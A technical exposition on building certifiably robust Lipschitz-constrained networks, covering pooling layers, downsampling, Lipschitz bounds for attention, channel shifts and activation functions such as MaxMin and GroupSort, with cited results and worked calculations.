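Average pooling has a smaller Lipschitz constant. A perturbation of length ε changes the average of a k×k window most when it is spread evenly over the k² values. Each value then changes by ε/k, and so does the average. If the windows don't overlap, the constant is therefore 1/k, which is 1/2 for 2×2 windows and 1/8 for a global average over an 8×8 map. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) gives the same rule for one-dimensional signals such as audio, where averaging ℓ values has a constant of 1/√ℓ.

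When windows overlap, the theorem's bound is 1/k times ⌈k/s⌉, which gives 2/3 for 3×3 windows at stride 2. Average pooling is linear, so its exact Lipschitz constant is its spectral norm, which approaches 5/9 for these windows as the map grows. The theorem's bound is therefore about 20% too high for large maps.

### What average and max pooling lose

A layer with a Lipschitz constant below 1 does no harm if the certificate uses that constant, because the Lipschitz bound then falls along with the margins. If the designer instead assigns every layer a constant of 1, the margins shrink but the bound stays the same. Four 2×2 average pools could then shrink the margins by a factor of up to 16.

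Multiplying the average over a k×k window by k raises the layer's Lipschitz constant from 1/k to exactly 1, but the layer still discards information. The four values in a 2×2 window can change in four perpendicular directions, and the average responds only to the one in which all four change equally. If one value rises by 1 and its neighbour falls by 1, the input moves by √2 but the average does not change, and no scaling factor can recover that difference. If two classes differ mainly in such details, the difference adds nothing to the margin.

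How much accuracy is lost by discarding directions depends on where the useful signal lies. In raw images, a certified network can lose many directions with little effect on its accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 images reduced from 3,072 dimensions to the 512 directions of greatest variance. These networks reached 61% CRA at 36/255, compared with 62% for full images, while an ordinary network fell from 94% to 91% clean accuracy. The discarded directions held only 2% of the variance, so an attacker could easily overwrite whatever they contained. This result does not carry over directly to pooling inside a network, where the signal may lie in any direction and average pooling keeps a fixed direction instead of the one with the most variance.

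Max pooling loses information in another way, because each output is the largest value in its window and small changes to the other values have no effect. During backpropagation, the largest value receives the whole gradient. With 2×2 windows, three quarters of the values therefore receive no training signal from a given image, and with global max pooling over an 8×8 map, 63 out of 64 receive none.

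When pooling windows do not overlap, max pooling preserves the norm of the gradient, because each output passes its full gradient to a different input. Average pooling over k × k windows also preserves the norm if its output is multiplied by k. Each output's gradient is then split into k² equal parts, each 1/k the size of the original, and their combined Euclidean length equals that of the original. Plain average pooling shortens the gradient by a factor of k.

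The table shows how far each of three changes to an 8×8 map of zeros moves the output of four kinds of global pooling. Each change has a length of 1.

| Change to the map | Average | Average × 8 | Maximum | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 values rise by 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| One value rises by 1 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the values rise by 1/8, half fall by 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 |

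### ℓ2-norm pooling

The last column covers ℓ2-norm pooling, which treats the values in each window as a vector and outputs its length, the square root of the sum of the squared values. The lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between the vectors, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz when windows do not overlap. It also preserves the length of the whole feature map, because the squared outputs have the same sum as the squared inputs.

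In L2-norm pooling, every nonzero value in the window receives a gradient in proportion to its size. For a window containing 3 and 4, the output is 5 and the incoming gradient is multiplied by 0.6 and 0.8, which form a vector of length 1. The gradient is undefined when every value in the window is zero. Adding a small constant under the square root avoids this, and the layer stays 1-Lipschitz because the constant makes the gradient slightly shorter.

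However, ℓ2-norm pooling discards all signs and the arrangement of the values. Windows containing (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (5, 0) all give 5. The three changes in the table also become indistinguishable, although they are far apart before pooling. The layer preserves distances from zero, but it can reduce the distance between two nonzero inputs to zero.

LipNeXt, the 2026 architecture from Hu and colleagues, uses this kind of pooling just before its classifier, computing one ℓ2 norm per channel over the whole map. The pooling layer replaces a more complex module in an earlier network, because LipNeXt's training method requires square weight matrices. LipNeXt shows that a strong certified network can contain global pooling, but the paper's ablations do not measure how much the pooling helps or hurts. They test the optimiser, the mixing of positions, the padding and the activation.

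With overlapping windows, ℓ2-norm pooling follows the same √n rule as max pooling, so it has the same factor of 3 for 3×3 windows with stride 1. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lipschitz-constrained version of SSD, which finds and labels objects in images. It replaces the ordinary max pools with ℓ2-norm pooling but keeps one 3×3 max pool with stride 1, accepting a factor of 3 in the Lipschitz bound for that layer. The paper gives two reasons for keeping it: the network stays closer to the original detector, and ℓ2-norm pooling preserves the gradient's length only when windows don't overlap.

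The factor is easier to accept in LipSSD than in a certified classifier, because Lébé and colleagues measure robustness with attacks, issue no certificates, and leave the part that predicts box positions unconstrained. In a certified classifier, the same layer would divide every radius by 3 unless the margins grew to match. The margins would grow that much only if the map contained isolated peaks like the bright pixel and the difference between the classes lay in those peaks.

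### Distance to a set

ℓ2-norm pooling is a special case of a larger family. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, treat the values to be pooled as a point and output its distance to a fixed or learned set of points. If the set contains only the origin, the output is the ℓ2 norm.

The distance from a point to any fixed set is a 1-Lipschitz function of the point. Let x be a point and m the point of the set nearest to it. For any other point y, the distance from y to the set is at most the distance from y to m. By the triangle inequality, the distance from y to m is at most ‖x − y‖ plus the distance from x to m, which is the distance from x to the set. Moving from x to y therefore raises the distance to the set by at most ‖x − y‖, and swapping x and y shows that it also falls by at most ‖x − y‖.

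Singla and Feizi's main argument for pooling by distance to a learned set is that max pooling can represent few functions. For example, it approximates the ℓ2 norm poorly. When two inputs both equal u, their maximum is u and their norm is about 1.41u, so the error grows without limit as u grows. The distance to a learned set can represent the norm exactly, as well as many other functions.

The distance to a complicated set in many dimensions is hard to compute, so the layer pools only two values at a time, treating them as the coordinates of a point in the plane. The set consists of two rays from the origin, at a learned angle θ above and below the positive horizontal axis. The layer outputs the distance to the nearer ray, with a minus sign if the point lies in the region between the rays that contains this axis. For a point at distance R from the origin and angle α from the axis, the output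 is R · sin(α − θ) if α is at most θ + 90°. For larger α, the nearest point of the set is the origin, so the output is R.

This layer halves the number of values and has one learned parameter. Like ℓ2-norm pooling, it preserves the gradient's norm during backpropagation, because the distance grows at a rate of 1 as a point moves directly away from the set. It discards the position along the ray, so all points at the same distance from the set produce the same output.

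Each block of the networks in the experiments moves every 2×2 group of positions into the channels, turning c channels into 4c, instead of pooling neighbouring positions directly. It then applies an orthogonal convolution, splits the resulting channels into two halves, and combines the halves value by value with either a maximum or the distance layer. A full network does this five times, starting with 32 channels of 32×32 positions (32,768 values) and ending with 1,024 channels at a single position.

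An ablation in the appendix of *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* changes only how the halves are combined. The table compares CRA on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the two methods.

| Convolutions after the first | Maximum, 36/255 | Distance, 36/255 | Maximum, 108/255 | Distance, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.1 | 62.2 | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 30.1 | 31.0 |
| 15 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 | 32.1 |
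| 20 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 60.1 | 31.2 | 30.4 |
| 30 | 59.7 | 59.2 | 29.2 | 28.8 |
| 35 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 28.1 | 26.6 |
| 40 | 55.7 | 54.2 | 26.1 | 23.9 |

At 36/255, the distance layer changes CRA by −2.3 to +2.1 points, averaging −0.4. At 108/255, it raises CRA for all four shallower networks and lowers it for all four deeper ones. The paper gives no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the changes at 36/255 for the four shallowest networks were +1.1, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.2 points.

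The paper's main results are much better, with gains of 3.1 to 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, but the ablation suggests that nearly all of the gain comes from a new final layer and a new certification method, which those networks use alongside the distance layer. A designer has little reason to prefer this distance layer to a maximum, although Singla and Feizi call their results preliminary and tested only one simple set.

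### Moving pixels into channels

The first step in those blocks is useful without pooling. It is called invertible downsampling, pixel unshuffle or rearrangement. Each 2×2 group of values in one channel becomes four channels with one value each, so a map with c channels and 32×32 positions becomes one with 4c channels and 16×16 positions. Because the layer only reorders values, it preserves every distance and the full gradient, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

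The rearrangement quadruples the number of channels, which makes later layers larger. An ordinary 3×3 convolution that keeps the number of channels has 9c² weights before the rearrangement and 144c² after it, 16 times as many. It has a quarter as many positions to process, so the arithmetic increases fourfold. If the networks in the ablation discarded nothing, they would end with 32,768 channels, and a square dense layer there would have over a billion weights.

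Designers therefore usually discard some channels after the rearrangement. Keeping only half of them has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and Singla and Feizi mention it as an alternative to taking the maximum. An orthogonal layer before this step can learn to move useful signal into the channels that are kept.

Other linear downsampling operations can be written as a rearrangement followed by a small matrix. For a 2×2 window, average pooling multiplies the four values by the row (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), and rescaled average pooling multiplies them by (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Keeping only every second position in each direction corresponds to (1, 0, 0, 0). *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) proves that this subsampling is 1-Lipschitz, but the operation discards three quarters of the values regardless of their content.

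### Strided orthogonal convolutions

A strided convolution downsamples with a learned matrix. With c input channels, a 2×2 kernel and a stride of 2, it takes 4c values at each position and produces one value per output channel. If there are 4c output channels, the matrix is square and can be orthogonal, so that the layer preserves every distance. With the more usual 2c output channels, the matrix can have perpendicular rows of length 1. The layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 1, preserves the gradient's length and keeps half of the input directions.

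Average pooling keeps one direction out of four in each channel, always the mean. A strided orthogonal convolution can keep more directions, combine channels and learn which directions to keep. However, keeping the kernel orthogonal during training takes extra work, especially when the kernel is larger than the stride and successive windows overlap. Some constructions support only a stride of 1, but others also allow larger strides, such as adaptive orthogonal convolution, which Lébé and colleagues use for one layer of LipSSD.

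### A dense layer instead of global pooling

Instead of using global pooling, a network can end by flattening the feature map into one long vector and applying a dense layer. Flattening keeps every value, so with 64 channels of 8×8 positions the classifier can use any combination of 4,096 values, compared with only the 64 channel means after rescaled global averaging.

If the final feature map has 64 channels and 64 positions, flattening it instead of using global pooling raises the number of weights in a ten-class dense layer from 640 to 40,960. The dense layer then works for only one image size and has to learn to recognise a feature separately at each position. Its output generally changes when an object moves across the image, whereas the output of global pooling stays nearly the same. If earlier layers have already reduced the map to a single position, as in Singla and Feizi's networks,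 flattening adds no weights and global pooling would have no effect.

Prach and Lampert tested whether the lack of pooling layers limits the performance of certified networks. Their 1-Lipschitz network downsamples by moving pixels into channels and ends in a linear layer, while the ordinary network they compare it with uses max pooling in both places. They trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture with different values of one loss parameter. One value gave 93.2% clean accuracy and a CRA of zero, and another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and a CRA of 61.7% at 36/255. A network without pooling can therefore come close to the clean accuracy of an ordinary network. The experiment does not show whether pooling would raise CRA, because none of the 1-Lipschitz networks used it.

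## Attention and other ways to mix distant positions

A convolution moves information only as far as its kernel reaches, so a network of 3×3 convolutions needs many layers before one side of an image can affect the other. Attention, the central layer of transformers, connects every pair of positions at once and computes the strength of each connection from the contents of the two positions. Certified networks usually lack pooling, batch normalisation and attention, but in their standard inference forms, only attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The constant is finite on bounded inputs such as images, so the practical objection to attention in an image classifier is that the constant is large and the known bounds on it are loose.

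### Dot-product attention

An attention layer takes N vectors, known as tokens. In an image classifier, each token describes one position or one patch of the image. Write the tokens x₁, …, x_N as the rows of a matrix X. A single attention head then computes

Att(X) = P X W_V, where P = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d).

Three learned matrices map each token x_i to a query (x_i W_Q), a key (x_i W_K) and a value (x_i W_V). The score for tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum, so every row of P contains positive weights that add up to 1. The output at position i is the average of all the values, weighted by row i of P. Transformers usually run several heads in parallel and combine their outputs with another matrix, W_O.

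The Lipschitz constant is infinite because P depends on X. If P were fixed, this would be a linear layer with a finite spectral norm.

### Why it has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz in any ℓp norm, and that adding biases to the queries and keys does not help. The argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and all weights equal 1. The output at position i is then the average of x₁, …, x_N with weights proportional to exp(x_i x_j). If x_i = 0, its derivative with respect to x_i is

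1/N + Var(x₁, …, x_N).

At x_i = 0 every score is zero, so all weights are equal and the output is the mean of the tokens. A small increase in x_i shifts weight from tokens with negative values to tokens with positive ones, which moves the average more when the tokens are farther apart. The derivative therefore grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

For three tokens, 0, s and −s, the variance is 2s²/3, so the derivative of the first output is 1/3 + 2s²/3, which is 1 at s = 1, 67 at s = 10 and 6,667 at s = 100. The output also changes sharply over larger steps. At s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its attention weights from a third each to about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and raises its output from 0 to 5.8.

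### What changes on bounded inputs

The proof needs tokens with arbitrarily large norms, which never occur in an image classifier because pixel values lie in a fixed range and transformers normalise tokens before attention. Kim and colleagues point out that any continuously differentiable layer has a finite Lipschitz constant on a closed and bounded set of inputs, but that this is little help without a tight bound. They also note that the range of inputs to each layer depends on the weights of earlier layers.

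Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, supplied a bound. Suppose that every token has a length of at most R, and write A for W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d. The constant of one head is then at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N).

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a simpler and smaller bound, ‖W_V‖ · √N · (1 + 2R²‖A‖). Both bounds grow with the square of the token length and the square root of the number of tokens. For 196 tokens, a common number for photographs, with ‖W_V‖ and R²‖A‖ both equal to 1, the bounds are 54 and 42. Castin and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on N, ‖W_V‖ · (1 + 3R²‖A‖) · exp(2R²‖A‖). It is lower in this example, at 30, but exceeds 10 billion once R²‖A‖ reaches 10. With several heads, the total bound is the sum of the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's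 part of W_O.

Better analysis cannot remove the factor √N in general. Castin and colleagues prove that when W_V is the identity, the constant is at least √(N − 1)/2 unless N is exponentially large in R² times a number that depends on the eigenvalues of A. That exponent was in the hundreds or more in the trained language models they checked, BERT and GPT-2, so the exception does not apply in practice. For 196 tokens, the constant is at least about 7. The cause is the same as for overlapping max pools, where one bright pixel changes several outputs. If most tokens give nearly all their weight to the same token, moving that token moves most of the outputs.

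Such inputs are unusual. On real text of up to 100 tokens, Castin and colleagues found that the local constant of attention layers grew roughly like N^(1/4) in most of the models they measured. It grew like √N on inputs they built to be difficult. When all tokens are identical, the local constant is only ‖W_V‖. For vision transformers, where N is fixed, they suggest dividing the layer's output by the bound. In the example above, this would mean dividing by at least 30, even though the layer's local constant is 1 at some inputs. Over two such layers, the combined factor would be at least 900. The division yields a valid certificate but leaves the product bound loose.

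A bound that uses the actual attention weights is tighter. At a given input X, Yudin and colleagues bound the local constant by

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · m),

where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the token matrix and m measures how strongly the softmax weights react to a change in the scores. For a row of weights p, the reaction is the spectral norm of diag(p) − pᵀp, and m is the largest value over all rows. It is close to 0 when one token receives all the weight, 1/N when all tokens receive the same weight, and at most 1/2, the value it approaches when two tokens share all the weight equally. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this bound was lower than the earlier ones for a large vision transformer.

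A certificate needs the largest value of this expression over every input within the certified radius, and m has to be 1/2 unless more is known about the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so its squared length is at most 3,072. Suppose that the layers before attention never lengthen the signal, that the three weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1, and that d and N are both 64. Then ‖X‖² is also at most 3,072, ‖A‖ is at most 1/8 and ‖P‖ is at most 8, so the bound is 8 + 384 = 392. Adding this one attention layer to a 1-Lipschitz network reduces the radius certified by a margin of 1 from 0.707 to 0.0018.

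Training can lower the local constants. Yudin and colleagues added a penalty on m to the loss, which clearly reduced the steepness of a vision transformer at the CIFAR-100 test images, but robustness improved only slightly. Under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2/255, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. This attack is harsher than the usual ℓ2 test, because changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.43, about three times the usual radius of 36/255. Still, CRA cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so the network's CRA at that perturbation size is at most 3.6%, however tight its bound.

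### Squared-distance attention

Kim and colleagues' remedy is to score tokens by distance instead of by dot product. The weights become

P_ij ∝ exp(−‖x_i W_Q − x_j W_K‖² / √d).

When attention scores are dot products, a token at zero gives equal weight to every other token, however far away. If the scores use squared distances instead, the weight of a distant token falls off faster than its distance grows. For the tokens 0, s and −s with unit weights, the derivative of the first output then stays below 1.7 for every s.

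Kim and colleagues show that the layer is Lipschitz for all inputs only if W_Q and W_K are the same matrix. When they are, each token's query equals its key, so its score with itself is the highest possible and tokens far from it receive little weight. With different matrices, a token's key can be far from its query. Two other tokens that are far apart can then share nearly all the weight, which makes the variance unlimited again.

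The proof also requires the layer to multiply its output by W_Q W_Qᵀ / √d. For a single head, the constant is at most

√(N/d) · (4φ⁻¹(N − 1) + 1) · ‖W_Q‖² ‖W_V‖ ‖W_O‖, where φ(x) = x·exp(x + 1).

The inverse function φ⁻¹ grows more slowly than the logarithm of N. The bound printed in the paper has ‖W_Q‖ where it should have ‖W_Q‖², so a program that copies it can issue false certificates. The error is visible when N = 1, because the softmax weight is then always 1 and the layer is the linear map x W_Q W_Qᵀ W_V W_O / √d. Doubling W_Q quadruples the Lipschitz constant of this map but only doubles the printed bound.

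For 196 tokens, d = 64 and matrices with a spectral norm of 1, the bound is about 24. It holds for tokens of any length, which is an improvement on dot-product attention. But the extra multiplication shrinks the signal by a factor of at least 8. When all tokens are identical, the layer's local constant is at most 1/8, so the bound is at least 190 times too high for such inputs.

Kim and colleagues tested the layer in language models that predict text one character at a time. They trained transformers of different depths at a fixed learning rate and compared their loss on test data.

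| Attention layer | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.032 | 1.017 | training failed | training failed |
| Squared distance, W_Q = W_K | 1.040 | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.027 |
| Squared distance, divided by its bound | 1.135 | 1.079 | 1.060 | 1.029 |

Using squared distances instead of dot products barely reduced accuracy and made deep models easier to train. When attention was also divided by the bound, here the tighter one for the ℓ∞ norm, a model needed 16 layers to match the performance of four layers of dot-product attention. None of these models could be usefully certified, because only the attention layers had a limit on their Lipschitz constants.

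### Cosine attention

LipsFormer, the image transformer that also introduced CenterNorm, scales queries and keys to unit length, so that each score is the cosine of the angle between them. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, writes the layer as

ν · softmax(τ · Q Kᵀ / (‖Q‖‖K‖)) · V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, τ controls how sharply the weights favour the highest score, and ν scales the output. Nair's refined version of LipsFormer's Lipschitz bound is

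ντN²‖W_K‖/√ε + ντN‖W_Q‖/√ε + 2νN‖W_V‖/√ε,

where ε is a small constant that keeps the normalisation from dividing by zero.

The values must also have limited length, although the layer's formula does not show this. Suppose there are three tokens in the plane, (1, 0), (0, s) and (0, −s), with unit weights and τ = ν = 1. Turning the first token slightly towards the second moves its output at a rate of about 0.42s, which is 42 at s = 100 and grows without limit as s increases. The division by √ε in the last term of the bound makes sense only if the layer normalises the values as well.

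For 196 tokens, with ε and all the other factors equal to 1, the bound is about 39,000. At ε = 10⁻⁵ it is over 12 million because, as in layer normalisation, scaling a very short vector to unit length stretches it by a large factor. Plain dot-product attention has a bound of 30 to 54 for tokens of limited length, so a bound that holds for all inputs is not necessarily small. Much of the gap may come from loose analysis, since the first bound grows with N² while the worst case for dot-product attention grows with √N.

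All of these calculations depend on the Lipschitz constant of the softmax, for which papers give three values. Many use 1. Nair proves that the constant is 1/2 in every ℓp norm, and Luo and colleagues confirm this for the Euclidean norm with their own proof and a numerical search. Nair mentions a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues that reports 1/4. Using 1 only makes a bound looser than necessary, but a bound that uses 1/4 may be too low, and its certificates would then be invalid. A simple check of the value 1/2 uses two tokens with equal scores, far above the scores of all others. If one of the two scores rises by 0.01 and the other falls by 0.01, the two weights change by about 0.005 each, half as much.

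### Attention that is 1-Lipschitz in the query

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, turn the variance from the cause of the problem into part of the solution. Let x be the token that asks and y₁, …, y_N the tokens it attends to, which form its context. Their layer computes

x − η · Σ_j p_j A y_j, with weights p_j ∝ exp(x · A y_j).

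The sum is the gradient, with respect to x, of the convex function log Σ_j exp(x · A y_j), so the layer takes one gradient descent step of size η. The layer's derivative is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors A y_j under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and the largest ‖A y_j‖². If η is at most 2 divided by that largest value, the eigenvalues of I − ηC lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x. In the example with context tokens 0, s and −s and A = 1, the largest allowed η is 2/s². The derivative at x = 0 is then 1 − (2/s²)(2s²/3) = −1/3 for any s.

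This guarantee assumes a fixed context. In an image classifier, each token is part of the other tokens' context, and an attacker can change them all. Furuya and colleagues prove that the layer also has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the context, but that constant can be large. For example, if all tokens have a length of at most 1 and A = 0.1·I, the guarantee allows η to be as large as 200. When every token is at zero, all weights are equal, and with η = 200, moving every token by δ changes each output by δ − 200 · 0.1 · δ = −19δ. A layer that is 1-Lipschitz in the query can therefore amplify a perturbation of the whole image 19-fold. A smaller η avoids this case, but a designer would need a limit on η that holds when the query and context change together.

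The paper's main result is that transformers built from such layers can approximate every function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a given finite Lipschitz constant in the context, on a bounded set and for any number of tokens. The theorem does not show that training finds good approximations. Furuya and colleagues also cite another 2026 design that derives a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer from convex functions, using a different kind of step.

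These layers have not yet produced a competitive certified classifier. Brau and colleagues write in their 2026 tutorial that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and that Lipschitz transformers have so far been more useful for stable training than for certification.

### Mixing positions with a fixed matrix

The bound from Yudin and colleagues has two terms, one for the averaging of tokens and one for the dependence of the attention weights on the input. Fixing the weights makes the layer linear and removes the second term, which contains the squared length of the input.

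A spatial MLP is the simplest way to do this. It replaces P with a learned N × N matrix W that mixes the positions of each channel, using the same weights for every image and every channel. Its Lipschitz constant is ‖W‖, however many channels there are. With a skip connection, the layer computes X + WX = (I + W)X, so its exact constant is ‖I + W‖, which the power method can estimate. The general rule for additions gives 1 + ‖W‖, which can be much larger. For example, if W = −2vvᵀ for a vector v of length 1, I + W is a reflection with a constant of 1, but the addition rule gives 3.

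A spatial MLP connects all positions in one layer, as attention does, and a designer can make its matrix orthogonal so that the layer preserves every distance between inputs. However, its connections are the same for every image, whereas attention can connect two patches because they show parts of the same animal. A spatial MLP also works for only one image size, and its number of weights grows with the fourth power of the map's width, so an 8×8 map needs 4,096 weights and a 32×32 map needs more than a million.

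### Shifts

A permutation takes the least computation of any fixed mixing matrix, has no weights and preserves every distance. Yudin and colleagues mention two image classifiers, ShiftViT and LipShiFT, that drop attention and instead shift some of the channels by a few positions. LipNeXt follows the same idea. Hu and colleagues draw on earlier findings that ordinary image classifiers keep their accuracy when they mix positions using operations without weights.

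LipNeXt's shift module divides the channels into five groups. Four groups move by one position, each in a different direction (left, right, up or down), and the fifth stays in place. Values that leave the map on one side re-enter on the opposite side, which makes the module a permutation. The best results came from moving 1/8 or 1/16 of the channels in each direction. With 1,024 channels and 1/16 moving in each direction, 64 channels move each way and 768 stay.

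Each block multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R, applies the shift S, and multiplies by Rᵀ. It then applies another orthogonal matrix M, adds a bias b and ends with a 1-Lipschitz activation σ:

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

The block adds p, a learned number for each position, to all channels. R lets the network learn which combinations of channels to shift, instead of always shifting the same channels. Since M and Rᵀ act one after the other, a designer can merge them into a single matrix after training.

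Rᵀ S R is mathematically a convolution, although Hu and colleagues describe the architecture as free of convolutions. Its kernel covers the central position and its four direct neighbours. The matrix at each of these five positions projects onto one group of directions in channel space, and the five matrices sum to the identity. The shift module therefore provides a restricted family of orthogonal convolutions with very little computation.

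### Which single-channel filters preserve distances

Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about single-channel convolutions with a stride of 1 and circular padding, which wraps the image around at its edges. According to the theorem, such a convolution preserves every distance if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The convolution is then a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

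As stated, the theorem is false for kernels that are large relative to the image. On a ring of four pixels, the kernel (−1, 1, 1, 1)/2 has four nonzero entries and preserves every distance, because its squared entries add up to 1 and its dot product with each shifted copy of itself is zero. For example, a shift by one position gives (−1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0. The kernel (−1, 2, 2)/3 also preserves every distance on a ring of three pixels. Placing either kernel in one row of a square kernel whose other entries are zero gives a counterexample on a small two-dimensional map.

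The theorem does hold if a k × k kernel acts on an image at least 2k − 1 pixels high and wide, and the proof is short. A convolution turns a single bright pixel into a copy of its kernel (or the kernel's mirror image, depending on convention) at that pixel's position. To preserve every distance, it must turn any two different pixels into perpendicular patterns, each of length 1. The kernel must therefore be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself.

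Suppose the kernel has at least two nonzero entries, and let a be the first and b the last in row-by-row order. If we shift a copy of the kernel so that its first nonzero entry lands on the original's last, the copy's other nonzero entries come later in that order, where the original has only zeros. The dot product of the two is therefore ab, which is not zero, and this contradicts the requirement. So the kernel has only one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1 because the kernel has length 1. The condition on the image size ensures that the copy does not wrap around and meet the original a second time. For a 3×3 kernel, 5×5 pixels are enough.

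A 1-Lipschitz filter that treats each channel separately therefore shrinks some distances unless it is a shift. Average pooling, for instance, erases the differences between the neighbouring values it averages. The theorem does not apply to convolutions that mix channels, which can have many nonzero entries and still preserve every distance, as Rᵀ S R does.

### Padding and position

Many networks pad images with zeros instead of wrapping around at the edges. A shift with zero padding is still 1-Lipschitz, but it loses the values it pushes off the map. On a 16×16 map with 1/8 of the channels moving in each direction, one shift discards 1/32 of all values. If the signal is spread evenly before each shift, 32 shifts leave about 36% of its squared length, or 60% of its length, and margins can shrink accordingly.

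Even so, Hu and colleagues found that zero padding gave better results than wrapping around when the network had no other information about position. This is probably because circular shifts, and matrices that are the same at every position, treat the top of an image the same as the bottom, whereas a border of zeros marks the edges. Hu and colleagues tested this explanation by adding the learned numbers p while keeping the circular shift, and this combination did best. Adding p, like adding any bias, does not change the Lipschitz constant, and the shift is still an exact permutation.

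Shifts need more blocks than attention to connect distant positions. On a 16×16 map that wraps around, the farthest position is eight rows and eight columns away. A shift moves a value by at most one row or one column per block, so it needs 16 blocks to cover that distance. 3×3 convolutions can also move values diagonally, so they need eight layers, while attention or a spatial MLP needs one. Extra depth can make up for this difference without raising the product bound when each layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

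## Activation functions

Orthogonal matrices and shifts are linear, and any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single one, so a network needs activation functions. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz and quick to compute, but certified networks usually replace it because it reduces the gradient's norm, which leaves the network less steep than its Lipschitz bound allows.

### What ReLU loses

During backpropagation, ReLU sets the gradient to zero wherever its input is negative. If each layer halves the gradient's squared length, ten layers reduce the squared length to 1/1,024 of its original value, and the length to 1/32. The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds stays at 1, so the certified radii are much smaller than the network's actual slope would justify.

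Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a plain network is linear if its gradient has length 1 at almost every input. The theorem covers networks with one output, weight matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1, and activations that act on each value separately, never decrease and have a slope of at most 1. The proof follows the gradient backwards. No layer can lengthen it, so it must keep its full length at every layer. The activation multiplies each entry of the gradient by a slope between 0 and 1, so every slope that affects the output must equal 1. An activation whose slope is always 1 only adds a constant, so the network is linear.

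A ReLU network whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent the absolute value |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. The obvious construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses two weight matrices, with entries (1, −1) and (1, 1), that each have a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both by √2 to meet the limit gives only |x|/2.

The ideal score for certification also has a gradient of length 1. Brau and colleagues point out that, with two classes, the largest possible certificate at any input is its distance to the decision boundary, and the gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere. A plain ReLU network can match this distance only if the boundary is flat, but ReLU networks with residual connections can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

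Anil and colleagues also measured this loss of slope in networks trained on handwritten digits, with orthogonal weights scaled so that the Lipschitz bound was 10. At the training images, the steepest slopes were close to 10 with a norm-preserving activation but only about 8 with ReLU. The constraint also pushed the ReLU units to be positive most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% of them were positive for all the training data and so acted linearly on it.

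### MaxMin and GroupSort

Anil and colleagues proposed sorting values instead of clipping them. Their activation function, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups of a fixed size and sorts each group. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum. For example, (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1), and both pairs have a length of √10, or about 3.16. ReLU turns the same pair into (0, 3), which has a length of 3. Because sorting only reorders values, it also only reorders the gradient during backpropagation.

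Sorting can bring two inputs closer together but can never move them further apart. For example, the pairs (−1, 3) and (3, −1) are 5.66 apart, but sorting in descending order turns both into (3, −1). If two pairs are already in the same order, sorting does not change the distance between them. If they are in opposite orders, say (a, b) with a ≥ b and (c, d) with c ≤ d, sorting lowers the squared distance by 2(a − b)(d − c), which is never negative.

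Sorting in larger groups lets a network fit more with the same number of layers. Anil and colleagues trained networks with 512 inputs to fit a cone, whose slope is 1 everywhere, using a score that equals 1 for a perfect fit. Three-layer networks scored 0.46 with ReLU, 0.72 with MaxMin and 1.00 when they sorted the whole layer as one group. With seven layers, the scores were 0.49, 0.88 and 1.00. A series of MaxMin layers can imitate a full sort by repeatedly swapping neighbours, but this takes many layers. However, the full sort is often harder to train, and most certified networks use MaxMin.

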